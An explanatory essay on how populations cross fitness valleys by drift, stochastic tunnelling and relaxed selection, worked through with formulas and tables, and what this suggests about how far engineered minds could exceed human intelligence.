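# Whether evolution can cross fitness valleys, and what that implies for the gap between human and optimal intelligence

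## The question and the biology it rests on

Natural selection makes heritable variants more common when their bearers leave more offspring. It acts only on differences currently present in a population, so a change that would help only in combination with several others, and is harmful until they arrive, tends to disappear before they do. Biologists picture the better design as lying across a "fitness valley" of less fit intermediates, and they have debated how populations might cross such valleys since at least the 1930s. The dispute also bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If valleys kept evolution from reaching better brains, engineers might be able to build minds far beyond the human one, though there may be less room for improvement if evolution could cross them.

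### A third of an eye

Scott Alexander's essay *Studies On Slack* (2020) begins with an imaginary planet whose animals have no eyes. An eye there consists of three parts, which have to evolve in order, and each part takes its own series of rare mutations. The parts do nothing until all three are present, and each one requires the animal to eat 1% more food. An animal with a complete eye would be much fitter than anything around it, but an animal with only one or two parts is slightly less fit than one with none.

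Eyes on Earth did not have this problem. *Peaks and Valleys* (Rogers 2011) describes the vertebrate eye as the product of many small changes, each an advantage in itself. Alexander says much the same before he turns to an invented eye on another planet, which is useful because it isolates the difficulty.

A mutation is a heritable change in an organism's DNA. In Alexander's example, each eye part takes a series of mutations. Treating each part as a single mutation makes the valley narrower but doesn't change its shape. A genotype is an organism's set of gene variants, and its fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring relative to other genotypes in the population. Suppose that needing 1% more food means having 1% fewer surviving offspring, an assumption Alexander does not state. If the blind animal's fitness is 1, an animal with Part 1 has a fitness of 0.99, an animal with Parts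 1 and 2 has 0.98, and an animal with the whole eye has 1 + *s*, where the selection coefficient *s* is the net advantage of the final genotype over the starting one. The valley's width *k* is the number of mutations needed to reach the fitter genotype (here three), and its depth δ is the fitness lost with each intermediate mutation (here 0.01).

Selection, the tendency of fitter genotypes to leave more descendants, works against the first animal with Part 1, but only by about one offspring in a hundred. Genetic drift is change due to chance, as when a rockfall kills the fitter animal or a variant happens to pass to four offspring rather than two. Such accidents nearly cancel out in a large population, but in a small one drift can carry even a harmful variant to fixation, the point at which every member carries it. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size *N*, the size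 of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. A herd of a thousand in which a few males father most of the young drifts like a much smaller herd.

Even helpful mutations usually die out. Under the standard approximations, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* explains for lay readers, a new mutation with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of reaching fixation. If it does, the process takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*. A mutation that adds 3% to fitness, a large advantage in nature, therefore dies out about 94% of the time. When it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and only about a hundred more if the population is five times as large. Neither formula covers Part 1, because its effect is negative. A harmful mutation can still reach fixation,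 but the chance shrinks very quickly as *N* grows.

The third part of the eye lowers fitness by 1% in an animal that lacks the other two parts, but gives sight to an animal that has them. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Fitness valleys require epistasis, because if each mutation always had the same effect, three harmful ones could never add up to a gain.

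Epistasis does not always produce a valley. In an example of Yudkowsky's, gene A helps by itself, while gene B adds 5% to fitness but only in animals that also carry A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is about 0.1%. In practice, B spreads only after A has spread, which may take a thousand generations, and a third gene that depends on B spreads later still. No ancestor along the way is less fit than its parents, but Yudkowsky estimates that a complex adaptation takes several million years to evolve like this. *The computational complexity of progress* describes another slow case, in which viable genotypes form a narrow, winding path and most mutations lead off it to genotypes that are not viable. In both cases, unlike that of the eyeless animals, the population can move to a genotype at least as fit as its current one.

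### Peaks, and why populations stay on them

Rogers introduces fitness landscapes with a word game. Changing one letter at a time turns "rat" into "rut", "rum" and then "sum", and every step is a meaningful word. But few single-letter changes to "brain of a rat" produce another meaningful phrase. A fitness landscape maps genotypes in a similar way. Neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation, and each genotype's height is its fitness.

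In Alexander's landscape, low ground stands for high fitness. Evolution resembles water running downhill, which collects in a puddle when a small hillock separates it from a deep pit. Population geneticists usually put high fitness at the top, so they would call his pit a peak and his hillock a valley.

A local optimum, or peak, is a genotype that no single mutation improves, though a better genotype may exist further away. The blind animals are at such a peak. Rogers draws a simpler landscape for an imaginary bird, with beak length on one axis and beak depth on the other. It has one peak for short, deep beaks, which crack hard seeds, and another, higher in his drawing, for long, shallow beaks, which probe crevices. Each point can stand for the average beak of a whole population, and selection pushes that average uphill. A population that starts on the slopes of the lower peak will therefore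 climb to its top and stop, however high the other peak is. *My thoughts on takeoff speeds*, a post on the pace of AI progress, adds that a population cannot jump to the higher peak because evolution has a bounded step size, meaning that the mechanics of reproduction limit how much can change from one generation to the next.

Bodies offer some evidence on whether real fitness landscapes have many such traps. In a giraffe, the nerve that serves the voice box runs from the head down into the chest, around an artery and back up, a path of about 20 feet, though the direct route is a foot. In men, the duct that carries sperm detours around the ureter, the tube from kidney to bladder. Evolution could unhook it by small steps only if the testes moved back inside the body, where it is too warm to make sperm well, and men partway through the change would have fewer children. Rogers concludes from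 flaws like these that fitness landscapes have many peaks.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the appendix as a further case. Before surgery, an inflamed appendix could easily kill, so having none might have been an advantage, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more often than a larger one. A lineage that shrank the organ gradually would therefore become less fit before it became fitter. They qualify this account with "if this story is correct", which seems right. Design flaws like this suggest that lineages got stuck, but they don't show how often lineages crossed valleys, because a population that has crossed one ends up with a good design and nothing odd for an anatomist to notice.

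Biologists disagree about how strict the rule against downhill movement is. In *Can Evolution Cross Adaptive Valleys?*, Rogers (2015) quotes Richard Dawkins's 1996 statement, "There can be no going downhill", and says that others are not sure. Rogers had written earlier that many evolutionists accept that complex adaptations often pass through harmful intermediate stages.

Alexander asks what could let the eyeless animals cross the fitness valley. Under perfectly intense competition, he argues, the animal with Part 1 always dies. With no competition, a few animals might drift into having eyes, but eyes would not spread. He thinks the best conditions lie somewhere in between. He calls the room to be worse off for a while and still survive "slack", a term he takes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The nearest biological term is relaxed selection, a condition in which fitness differences between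 genotypes are smaller than usual. Models and experiments are needed to determine how much this speeds up a crossing. Only some of his illustrations involve relaxed selection. Disasters that leave empty land to recolonise do relax selection, since for some generations there is plenty for everyone. A variant that fixes by chance in a small, isolated mountain valley is an example of drift, and the fitness differences there may be as large as usual.

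The essay moves from biology to monopolies, tariffs, academic tenure, stock exchanges and the patience of a medieval monk. Alexander does not discuss AI in it, and the inference from fitness valleys to machine intelligence is not his.

### The inference about intelligence

In its fullest form the inference has five steps.

1. Selection keeps mainly those changes that help at once.
2. Populations therefore rarely reach designs that lie behind fitness valleys.
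3. Better designs for thinking than the human brain lie behind such valleys.
4. Engineers can reach those designs.
5. So the headroom above humans is large.

Headroom is the distance between human cognitive ability and the best achievable under a stated set of constraints.

Steps 1 and 2 belong to biology. Population genetics can put numbers on "mainly" and "rarely", and laboratory populations can test them.

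Step 3 makes two claims about the brain, that better designs exist and that fitness valleys kept our ancestors from reaching them. Bostrom and colleagues, who write about human enhancement rather than AI, ask why any proposed improvement to the body has not already evolved. Part of their answer is a list of things evolution could not do, and crossing a valley is only one of them. Biology may be unable to produce some traits at all, such as tooth enamel made of diamond. Other traits may not have had time to evolve. For example, a variant that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand to half the population. They add that these categories overlap, since a trait may take very long to evolve because a valley stands in the way.

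Step 4 is a claim about engineering, usually supported by contrasting blind variation with planning. Yudkowsky points to a programmer who can spend an afternoon designing a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts, none of which had to be useful alone. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a genetic engineer, who can start from the goal, work out which changes it requires and make them all together. But making many changes at once helps only if the engineer knows which changes to make, and both sources give reasons for caution. Yudkowsky concedes that people cannot yet build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what the best technology still cannot.

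Step 5 is the conclusion, and the word "large" in it depends on how much better the designs in step 3 are.

Some writers reach a similar conclusion through simpler arguments that don't depend on fitness valleys. AISafety.info's introductory article *Human level is not the limit* argues that evolution cannot plan ahead and that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked. That is mostly an argument about timing, and it would hold even on a landscape with a single peak, provided we had not yet reached it. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, appeals instead to the constraints on an evolved brain's computing power, speed and memory.

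The opposite inference starts by denying step 2. If populations cross valleys readily, or usually find a way round them, animal lineages would have reached many peaks, not only the nearest, in the more than half a billion years that animals have had nervous systems. Whatever they arrived at should be closer to the best available, so humans would be nearer the optimum and engineers would find less left to improve. Jacob Cannell defends a related conclusion on the basis of physical limits rather than how populations move across landscapes. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports his view that the brain already lies on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, which means that no design could improve on one of these without giving up some of another.

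### Three meanings of "optimal"

Both inferences use the idea of an optimum, and it can mean at least three things.

One kind of optimum is the best design for reproduction. It is the only kind that a fitness landscape contains, and thinking counts toward it only to the extent that it leads to surviving offspring. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Bostrom and colleagues, so a brain that reasoned better but used more energy could easily have left people who were often short of food with fewer surviving offspring. Whether humans were ever at such an optimum is a separate question. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) starts from the observation that the human brain is both in evolutionary flux and at a local optimum, two descriptions that are in tension.

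Another is the best design for thinking within a human body. The brain must still consist of living cells, grow from an embryo and run on food, but its design no longer has to maximize reproductive success. Bostrom and colleagues discuss changes such as a slightly longer period of brain growth in infancy, which would have been risky for hunter-gatherers but may be feasible now that food is plentiful.

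The last is the best design for thinking under physics alone, in any material, at any size and with any supply of power.

These stand in a fixed order. Every human-bodied design is also a physically possible one, and the design that is best for reproduction is one of the human-bodied designs. If *T* measures thinking ability, then

*T*(fittest human-bodied design) ≤ highest *T* in a human body ≤ highest *T* that physics allows.

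The size of each gap is an empirical question, and either could be close to zero. Actual humans may not have reached their reproductive optimum, and if so they could think either worse or better than a population that had.

By definition, a fitness valley has a fitter genotype on its far side. A brain that thought better but left fewer descendants would be less fit, so selection would not take a population there even if it could cross every valley. Step 3 therefore needs designs that think better and would also have left more descendants. A silicon mind, which Bostrom and colleagues think evolution could probably never have produced, has no position on the landscape because no genotype encodes it.

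## How a population crosses a fitness valley by chance

Selection alone would leave the eyeless animals where they are, but population geneticists have found two ways that mutation and drift can take a population across a valley. In sequential fixation, the whole population moves down into the valley, one mutation at a time, and then climbs out on the far side. In stochastic tunnelling, most of the population stays on its peak while a small family of less fit animals survives long enough to pick up the remaining mutations needed to cross. Small populations cross mainly by sequential fixation and large ones by tunnelling, and "large" can mean as few as several hundred individuals.

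Most of the models below describe haploid, asexual organisms, which have one copy of each gene and inherit their whole genotype from a single parent, apart from new mutations. Many microbes come close to this, but humans have two copies of most genes and reproduce sexually.

### Sequential fixation

Suppose a population consists of *N* identical eyeless animals, and then one is born with Part 1 of the eye, which gives it a fitness of 1 − δ. Its descendants nearly always die out, but occasionally drift carries Part 1 to fixation, which puts the whole population in the valley. The population stays there until drift also carries Part 2 to fixation. Selection then helps the third mutation spread.

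The slow part is waiting for a harmful mutant to take over. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, use a standard formula for the chance of this. For a single new mutant with cost δ in a haploid population of size *N*, it is

(e^(2δ) − 1) / (e^(2*N*δ) − 1).

If *N*δ is well below 1, the result is close to 1/*N*, the same as for a mutation with no effect on fitness. If *N*δ is well above 1, the denominator grows exponentially and the chance becomes very small. With Alexander's figure of a 1% fitness loss per part, *N*δ equals 1 in a population of 100.

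| Population size *N* | *N*δ | Chance of fixation, no cost | Chance of fixation, 1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 316 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 24 billion |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸ |

The exact numbers depend on how a model handles reproduction. The formula above fits the Wright–Fisher model, in which a new generation replaces the old one all at once. In the Moran model, individuals reproduce one at a time, and each offspring replaces another individual. This makes drift about twice as strong, so the mutant's chance of taking over the population starts to collapse at a somewhat larger population size, but it still falls exponentially. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* gives this chance as roughly *r*^*N* for a mutant whose reproductive rate is a fraction *r* of everyone else's.

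*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) converts fixation chances into waiting times. The mutation rate, μ, is here the chance that a newborn carries the next mutation the design needs. The paper assumes that μ is far below 1/*N*², so that each mutant either takes over or dies out before another appears. The population produces *N*μ mutants per generation, so the average wait for a successful one is 1/(*N*μ × fixation chance) generations. In the paper's landscape all the intermediates are equally fit, so only the first step goes downhill. Unless the valley is very shallow, that step takes nearly all the time.

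Alexander's eye has two downhill steps. If μ is 10⁻⁵, a population of 100 needs about 320,000 generations to fix Part 1 and about as many more to fix Part 2. In a population of 1,000, Part 1 alone would take more than two trillion generations. Draghi, Ogbunugafor and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed selection can speed the evolution of complex adaptations*, call this route "a virtual impossibility" for large populations when the intermediates are significantly harmful. If it were the only route, step 2 of the inference about intelligence would need little further argument.

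### Stochastic tunnelling

A harmful mutation doesn't have to spread to the whole population before the next one arrives. John Gillespie described this possibility in the 1980s, and its name, stochastic tunnelling, comes from cancer research, where the population is a patch of tissue and the individuals are cells. A cell typically has two working copies of a tumour suppressor gene, which restrains growth, and it may gain an advantage over its neighbours only when it has lost both. *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (2003) models tissues in which nearly all the cells are alike most of the time, with occasional "stochastic tunnels" from one uniform state to another. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) reduced the problem to three types, with type 0 mutating to type 1 and type 1 to type 2. A type 1 lineage can produce type 2 whether it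 eventually takes over or goes extinct. *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) extended the theory to valleys of any width.

Tunnelling depends on how many animals the first mutant's lineage contains before it dies out. A mutant with a fitness disadvantage of δ leaves on average 1 − δ offspring, (1 − δ)² grandchildren and so on. Including the mutant itself, the total is 1/δ. With a 1% disadvantage, the lineage contains on average 100 animals over its whole existence, and each birth is another chance for the second mutation.

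Families vary widely around this average. Most vanish within a few generations, but a few become quite large. Draghi and colleagues give a formula for the largest size a family reaches, which implies that about one family in 170 will at some point have 100 living members and about one in 2.3 million will have 1,000. In a population of 10,000 with μ = 10⁻⁵, a new family starts every ten generations on average, and about ten carriers are alive at any time. They make up a thousandth of the population, so average fitness barely changes. When a crossing succeeds, the population moves from one peak to the other, and very few of its members ever carry an intermediate genotype.

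A newborn could also acquire both mutations at once, with probability μ². Families of carriers make the double mutant about 1/δ times as common as it would be if it arose only this way, or 100 times as common in this example.

Tunnelling overtakes sequential fixation when a new mutant is more likely to have a successful double mutant among its descendants than to take over the population. Ochs and Desai give a formula for the population size at which this happens. For a two-mutation valley with δ = 0.01 and a final advantage of *s* = 0.1, that size is about 230 individuals if μ is 10⁻⁵ and about 580 if μ is 10⁻⁸. Populations near this size are the slowest to cross, because they are too large for drift to fix the intermediate and too small to produce many double mutants. With μ at 10⁻⁵, their formulas imply a wait of about 300,000 generations for a population of 100, about 1.3 million for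 300, and about 50,000 for 10,000.

### How long tunnelling takes

For a valley two mutations wide (*k* = 2), Draghi and colleagues build the rate of crossing from four quantities.

- The population produces *N*μ first mutants per generation.
- Each first mutant founds a family with an expected size of 1/δ.
- Each member of that family has a chance μ of producing the double mutant.
- The double mutant escapes early extinction, and goes on to take over, with probability *s*/(1 + *s*).

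Multiplying them gives the number of successful crossings per generation. The average wait is its inverse:

*t* ≈ δ(1 + *s*) / (*N*μ²*s*) generations, for *k* = 2.

A valley of width three adds one more stage. Carriers of two harmful mutations have a cost of 2δ, so their families have an expected size of only 1/(2δ), and another factor of μ comes in for the third mutation. Draghi and colleagues arrive at

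*t* ≈ 2δ²(1 + *s*) / (*N*μ³*s*) generations, for *k* = 3.

Both formulas are for the Moran model. In the Wright–Fisher model, which gives the 2*s* rule for helpful mutations, the final mutant is twice as likely to succeed and the waits are half as long.

For both widths, the formulas hold only if δ is much larger than 1/*N*, because otherwise drift might fix the intermediate. δ must also be much larger than the square root of μ*s*/(1 + *s*), because below that level the families grow and shrink almost as if they had no fitness disadvantage. The *k* = 3 formula also depends on the assumptions that δ is well above the square root of μ, which keeps the intermediate families small, and that selection strongly favours the final genotype. The paper's simulations agreed with the *k* = 3 formula when these conditions held.

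In this example, the eyeless population has 10,000 animals, each part of an unfinished eye lowers fitness by 1%, and the finished eye raises it by 10%. The table shows the average wait for these animals at two mutation rates, and for a population of a billion microbes with the same fitness effects.

| Mutations needed | μ | *N* = 10,000 | *N* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ generations | 1.1 million generations |
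| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 110,000 generations | formula fails (see below) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ generations | 2.2 × 10¹² generations |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 220 million generations | 2,200 generations |

The 220-million-generation entry barely meets one of the conditions, because δ is only about three times the square root of μ, which is 0.003. But the fuller calculation in Draghi and colleagues' supplement gives a wait just 3% longer.

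For an animal with a generation of 25 years, 110,000 generations last about 2.8 million years, and 220 million generations last 5.5 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. A microbe that divides every hour goes through 2,200 generations in about three months. For the table cell without a number, the formula gives a wait of about one generation, which is less time than the families of carriers need to build up. Such a population soon produces double mutants continually, and most of the remaining delay is the roughly 400 generations that one of them needs to spread.

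The advantage of the finished design hardly affects the wait. The wait depends on the advantage, *s*, only through the factor (1 + *s*)/*s*, which is 11 for a 10% advantage and is never below 1. So an eye that made its owner a thousand times fitter would arrive at most 11 times sooner than one that gave a 10% advantage. A brain design could be far better than ours and still be out of reach if enough harmful steps lay in between.

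These waits are averages, and actual times vary widely. The waiting time has roughly an exponential distribution, like the time until a radioactive atom decays, so a population that has waited a million generations is no closer to crossing than it was at the start. Some populations also cross early. If the average is 110,000 generations, about one population in a hundred crosses within the first 1,100. A lineage of animals that faces a hundred separate valleys of this kind can expect to cross one of them in about 1,100 generations, though nobody can predict which one.

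Once a successful family has appeared, the remaining steps are quick. Ochs and Desai estimate that the double mutant typically arises after about 1/δ generations, which is 100 here. It then takes about 180 more generations to spread through a population of 10,000.

### How many mutations would serve

In the worked example, changing μ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ shortens the wait by a factor of a million for two mutations and a billion for three. The lower rate is plausible for one exact change to one letter of DNA, and the higher rate for a step that any of about a thousand different changes could supply. The usual example of the higher rate is breaking a gene, because many different mutations can stop a protein from working. This is partly why tunnelling is so useful for explaining tumours. Building a particular new function may require changes to a few exact letters. Whether a population could have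 crossed a given valley therefore often depends on how many different mutations would have supplied each step, which biologists mostly don't know for complex organs.

The order of the mutations also matters, but less than the size of the target. Gokhale and colleagues compared a single fixed order with one in which *d* mutations can arise in any order, which opens *d*! different paths. When the first harmful step takes up most of the time, free order makes the crossing about *d* times faster. For tunnelling, with the same mutation rate at each site, free order makes it *k*! times faster, or six times for a valley of width three. A thousandfold larger target makes crossing the same valley a billion times faster.

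These calculations are for haploid, asexual organisms. In a sexual species, mutations from different individuals can come together in one descendant, but mating can also break up a successful combination. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) show in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that this mixing can speed up a crossing or slow it down. *Game changing mutation* (2025), which models haploid organisms that reproduce sexually, describes cases in which a crossing takes only one mutation, rather than the usual minimum of two. The 2.8 million years in the worked example is therefore not an estimate for humans.

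### Wide valleys

The pattern continues beyond three mutations. The general result of Draghi and colleagues, under the same conditions, is

*t* ≈ (*k* − 1)! δ^(*k* − 1) (1 + *s*) / (*N*μ^*k* *s*).

Requiring *k* + 1 mutations instead of *k* multiplies the wait by *k*δ/μ. In the example with μ at 10⁻⁵, requiring a fourth mutation multiplies the wait by 3,000, to 660 billion generations. With fitness losses of this size, no population of large animals could reach a design that needs five or six harmful steps, unless there is another route.

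A valley is much easier to cross when the intermediates reduce fitness less. If they don't reduce it at all, the landscape has a flat plateau instead of a valley. In the example, removing the disadvantage makes a first mutant about ten times more likely to found a successful line when two mutations are necessary, and about 2,000 times more likely when three are. Weissman and colleagues found that large populations can cross even wide valleys quickly if the intermediates are nearly neutral. So a valley's width alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to cross. To judge whether evolution could have reached a better brain, we would need to know how much each intermediate stage would have reduced fitness, which we can't infer from the number of parts.

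*Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (Bovier, Coquille and Smadi, 2018) proves results for very large populations crossing wide valleys, in a model where the population size can vary. If mutation is frequent enough, the population contains some of every intermediate type at almost all times, and the crossing takes only as long as the final type needs to grow. At lower mutation rates, the population waits for a lucky lineage, and the wait has the exponential distribution described above. At extremely low rates, the population dies out before it crosses. Ignoring constants, the first case applies to a valley of width *L* when the population is larger than 1/μ^*L*. For μ = 10⁻⁵ and *L* = 3, that is 10¹⁵ individuals, which microbes can reach but mammals cannot.

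*Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) relaxes some of the simplifications by modelling an environment that cycles through several phases. When the intermediates are unfit in every phase, a crossing is so rare, and so fast once it begins, that it effectively happens within one phase. The overall crossing rate can therefore be calculated by combining the rates for each phase. The mathematics is harder if an intermediate can grow for a while in a favourable phase, which gives the population a temporary stopping place in the valley. Bovier and Kraut (2026) cover crossings in changing environments in their lecture notes, *Stochastic individual-based models*.

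*Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) adds chance differences between individuals with the same genotype. These differences can speed up a crossing, presumably because some carriers of a harmful genotype are fitter than expected from their genes. Such differences are common in living things, so models that leave them out may overestimate how long some crossings take.

### When an easier path is open

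So far we have assumed that the eyeless animals have no other helpful mutations available. Real populations usually do, and one may spread long before the population crosses the valley. If that mutation also makes the far side useless or unreachable, the population can no longer benefit from crossing.

Ochs and Desai modelled a population that can evolve along either of two mutually exclusive paths. On the uphill path, a single mutation immediately brings a small advantage, while the other path requires a harmful mutation and then a second mutation, which together bring a larger advantage. They calculated how often the population ends up with the larger advantage and compared the results with simulations of 1,000 trials for each combination of settings.

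The answer depends on population size in an unexpected way. The table gives the results of their formulas for an uphill mutation that raises fitness by 1% and a valley that lowers fitness by 1% before leading to a 10% advantage, with every mutation rate set to 10⁻⁵.

| Population size | Main route across the valley | Chance of taking the valley path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | sequential fixation | 36% |
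| 100 | sequential fixation | 11% |
| 1,000 | tunnelling | about 1% |
| 10,000 | tunnelling | 1–2% |
| 1,000,000 | tunnelling, with intermediates always present | about 70% |

In the smallest populations, drift is so strong that a slightly harmful mutation does almost as well as a slightly helpful one, but this changes as the population grows. At 10,000 individuals, a successful uphill mutant appears about every 500 generations and a successful valley crossing about every 50,000, so the population nearly always takes the uphill path first.

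A larger population produces both kinds of success more often, in the same ratio. But in a population of a million, the uphill mutant needs many generations to spread, and meanwhile many animals still have the original genotype. Their descendants keep producing double mutants, and a double mutant that appears in time can outcompete the uphill one because its advantage is larger. For very large populations, Ochs and Desai give the chance of this as 1 − e^(−2*N*Γ), where Γ combines the mutation rates and fitness effects. They describe such populations as having more evolutionary "foresight". The word is a metaphor, since a large population differs only in producing more mutants before the uphill one takes over.

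Animals with large brains tend to have populations in the middle of this range or not far above it, where the uphill path does best. For such animals, a valley crossing has to be quick enough in absolute terms and also beat whatever small improvements are available at the time. This competition matters less if taking one path doesn't rule out the other. Thicker fur, for instance, would probably leave the three parts of an eye as useful as before, so a population that evolved the fur first could still cross the valley later. An improvement to the same organ is more likely to rule out the alternative, because a lineage that has refined one kind of eye would have to take it apart to build another.

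## Whether weaker competition helps a population cross

Alexander claims that a species improves fastest when competition is "somewhere in the middle" between total and absent. There is good reason to expect something like this because, as *With a little help from my friends* explains, opposite conditions favor the two stages of a crossing. Mild selection lets carriers of a single harmful mutation survive longer, so the fitter genotype appears sooner, but it also hinders that genotype's spread. Which effect matters more depends mostly on how many mutations the crossing requires.

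### Two mutations or more

Draghi and colleagues represent relaxed selection by multiplying the cost δ and the final advantage *s* by the same fraction, *c*. If *c* is 0.1, an eye part that used to lower fitness by 1% lowers it by 0.1%, and a finished eye that used to raise it by 10% raises it by 1%. In their general formula for the wait, δ appears to the power *k* − 1 on top and *s* appears once underneath, so the wait changes by a factor of about

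*c*^(*k* − 1) / *c* = *c*^(*k* − 2).

When *k* is 2, this factor is 1. Tenfold weaker selection makes families of carriers ten times larger, so they produce ten times as many double mutants, but each double mutant is about ten times less likely to take over. When *k* is 3, each of the two harmful stages produces ten times as many carriers, while the final mutant is still only about ten times less likely to take over, so the factor is 10.

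The table applies the formula to the earlier population of 10,000 animals, with μ at 10⁻⁵. The speed-ups are not exact powers of ten because the calculation includes a small correction, (1 + *cs*)/(1 + *s*).

| Mutations needed | Wait at full strength | Wait at one-tenth strength | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110,000 generations | 101,000 generations | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 220 million generations | 20 million generations | 11 times |
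| 4 | 660 billion generations | 6 billion generations | 109 times |

The fuller equations in the paper's supplement change these entries by about 10% at most. Relaxed selection helps most with the widest valleys, but animals are also least likely to cross those, and six billion generations is still far too long.

Simulations in the same paper show the pattern without relying on the formula. Draghi and colleagues gave populations of 500,000 individuals 5,000 generations to cross, and varied δ and *s* over more than three orders of magnitude, with at least 200 runs for each combination. Reducing δ and *s* together hardly changed the chance of crossing when it required two mutations, but raised it substantially over large parts of the range when it required three or four.

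All this assumes that the disadvantage of the unfinished eye and the benefit of the finished one shrink together, but on Alexander's planet they might not. Each part requires 1% more food, which hardly matters when food is plentiful, but an animal that can see may still escape more predators. If only δ falls, the wait shrinks by a factor of *c*^(*k* − 1), so a tenfold reduction makes even a two-mutation crossing ten times faster. The term "slack" covers both cases, but the length of the wait depends on which fitness differences shrink.

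### When relaxing selection stops helping

The scaling fails at the same points as the tunnelling formula. In a population of 10,000, weakening selection a hundredfold brings δ down to 1/*N*. Larger populations first reach the other limit, where δ is roughly the square root of μ*s*/(1 + *s*). Below that limit, the fitness loss from the last harmful mutation hardly matters, so weakening selection another tenfold speeds up a three-mutation crossing only about threefold. Once selection is so weak that none of the fitness losses matter, weakening it further only makes the final combination of mutations less likely to take over. Draghi and colleagues find these limits in the Moran model and report none in the Wright–Fisher model. But their Wright–Fisher result depends on dropping a term that becomes large at about the same point, so the limits probably apply to both models.

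The finished design also has to spread, which takes time proportional to 1/*c*. For the earlier population of a billion microbes, with three mutations needed and μ at 10⁻⁵, waiting and spreading together take about 2,600 generations with competition at full strength, about 1,900 at half strength and more than 4,000 at one-tenth strength, so an intermediate level is fastest. For the 10,000 animals, spreading takes a negligible part of the total time, and the best level of competition is much lower.

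With no selection at all, the animals in the model would accumulate all three parts in about 3/μ, or 300,000, generations, because neutral mutations reach fixation at a rate of μ per generation whatever the population size. With selection at one-tenth strength, they need 20 million. Alexander would not expect this result, but the model has no back-mutation, so nothing breaks a part once it has arisen. If mutations broke each part ten times as often as they built it, a population without selection would have all three working parts only about 1/1,300 of the time. Alexander is right that eyes wouldn't catch on without competition, but the reason is that mutations would keep breaking the parts, which this model leaves out.

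Relaxed selection can also change which path a population takes, even where it doesn't change the speed of a crossing. Ochs and Desai modelled populations that could either make a small uphill gain or cross a valley, and a population of 10,000 took the valley path only 1–2% of the time. If every fitness effect is a tenth as large, successful uphill mutants become ten times rarer while successful crossings stay about as frequent, so the chance of taking the valley path rises to 8% or more. This effect may matter more in practice than the speed-up, since real populations usually have some easy improvement available.

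### Several environments at once

Selection on a trait can be weaker when the trait matters in only some of the places where a species lives. Draghi and colleagues simulated this with populations of 504,000 individuals spread over up to ten environments. Each environment had its own three-mutation valley, whose genes affected fitness only there. A population in one environment had about a 10% chance of crossing its valley within 5,000 generations. In the same time, a population spread over ten environments typically crossed more than four of its ten valleys, whereas ten separate 10% chances would give one crossing on average.

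The *c*^(*k* − 2) scaling explains most of this. With ten environments, each set of genes is under selection about a tenth of the time, so *c* is about 0.1. A crossing rate ten times higher would turn a 10% chance into about 65%, and the simulated populations managed somewhat more than 40%. The result held whether each individual lived in one environment or visited all of them, and whether it competed with the whole population or only with its neighbours, though local competition helped slightly. (A crossing here meant that the final genotype reached 1% of the population, which is short of fixation.)

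Draghi and colleagues released this work as a preprint in July 2024, and it may not have passed peer review, since the US National Science Foundation's record still lists the preprint server bioRxiv as its publisher. A more serious reservation is that many real genes affect several traits. A gene that shapes the brain probably matters almost everywhere an animal goes, in which case selection on it would relax much less than in the simulation.

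The Omicron variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 may be a natural example of relaxed selection. It carries several mutations that are probably harmful individually but helpful together. Draghi and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that these mutations accumulated during a long infection in a patient with a weakened immune system, where viruses with only some of them could survive.

Chance differences between genetically identical individuals can also help a population cross a valley. In the computer model of *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, differences that last for several generations weaken selection against the intermediates, which speeds up crossings.

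Alexander's claim covers both crossing a given valley sooner and finding a better design. In *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation*, Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol (2025) model groups connected by rare migration on landscapes with many peaks. In most of these landscapes, the first peak the population reaches is higher when uneven migration partly suppresses selection. This supports Alexander's claim about finding better designs, at least for the early part of a climb.

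### Wright's shifting balance

Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory describes how a whole species might cross fitness valleys. According to Nautilus, Wright came to see evolution as a series of leaps between peaks. His theory applies to a species that consists of many small, partly isolated groups, and it has three phases.

1. Drift carries one group down from its peak and across a valley.
2. Selection within that group takes it up the new, higher peak.
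3. The group thrives and sends out more migrants than the others, and these spread the new design through the species.

In a simple calculation, the first two phases can go much faster when a population is divided into small herds. Suppose 100,000 eyeless animals live in 1,000 herds of 100, with no movement between herds and no mutations that undo a part. At the rates worked out earlier, a single herd needs about 640,000 generations to cross, but the first of the 1,000 herds to do so should have a complete eye in under 20,000. One well-mixed population of 100,000 would need about 11 million generations.

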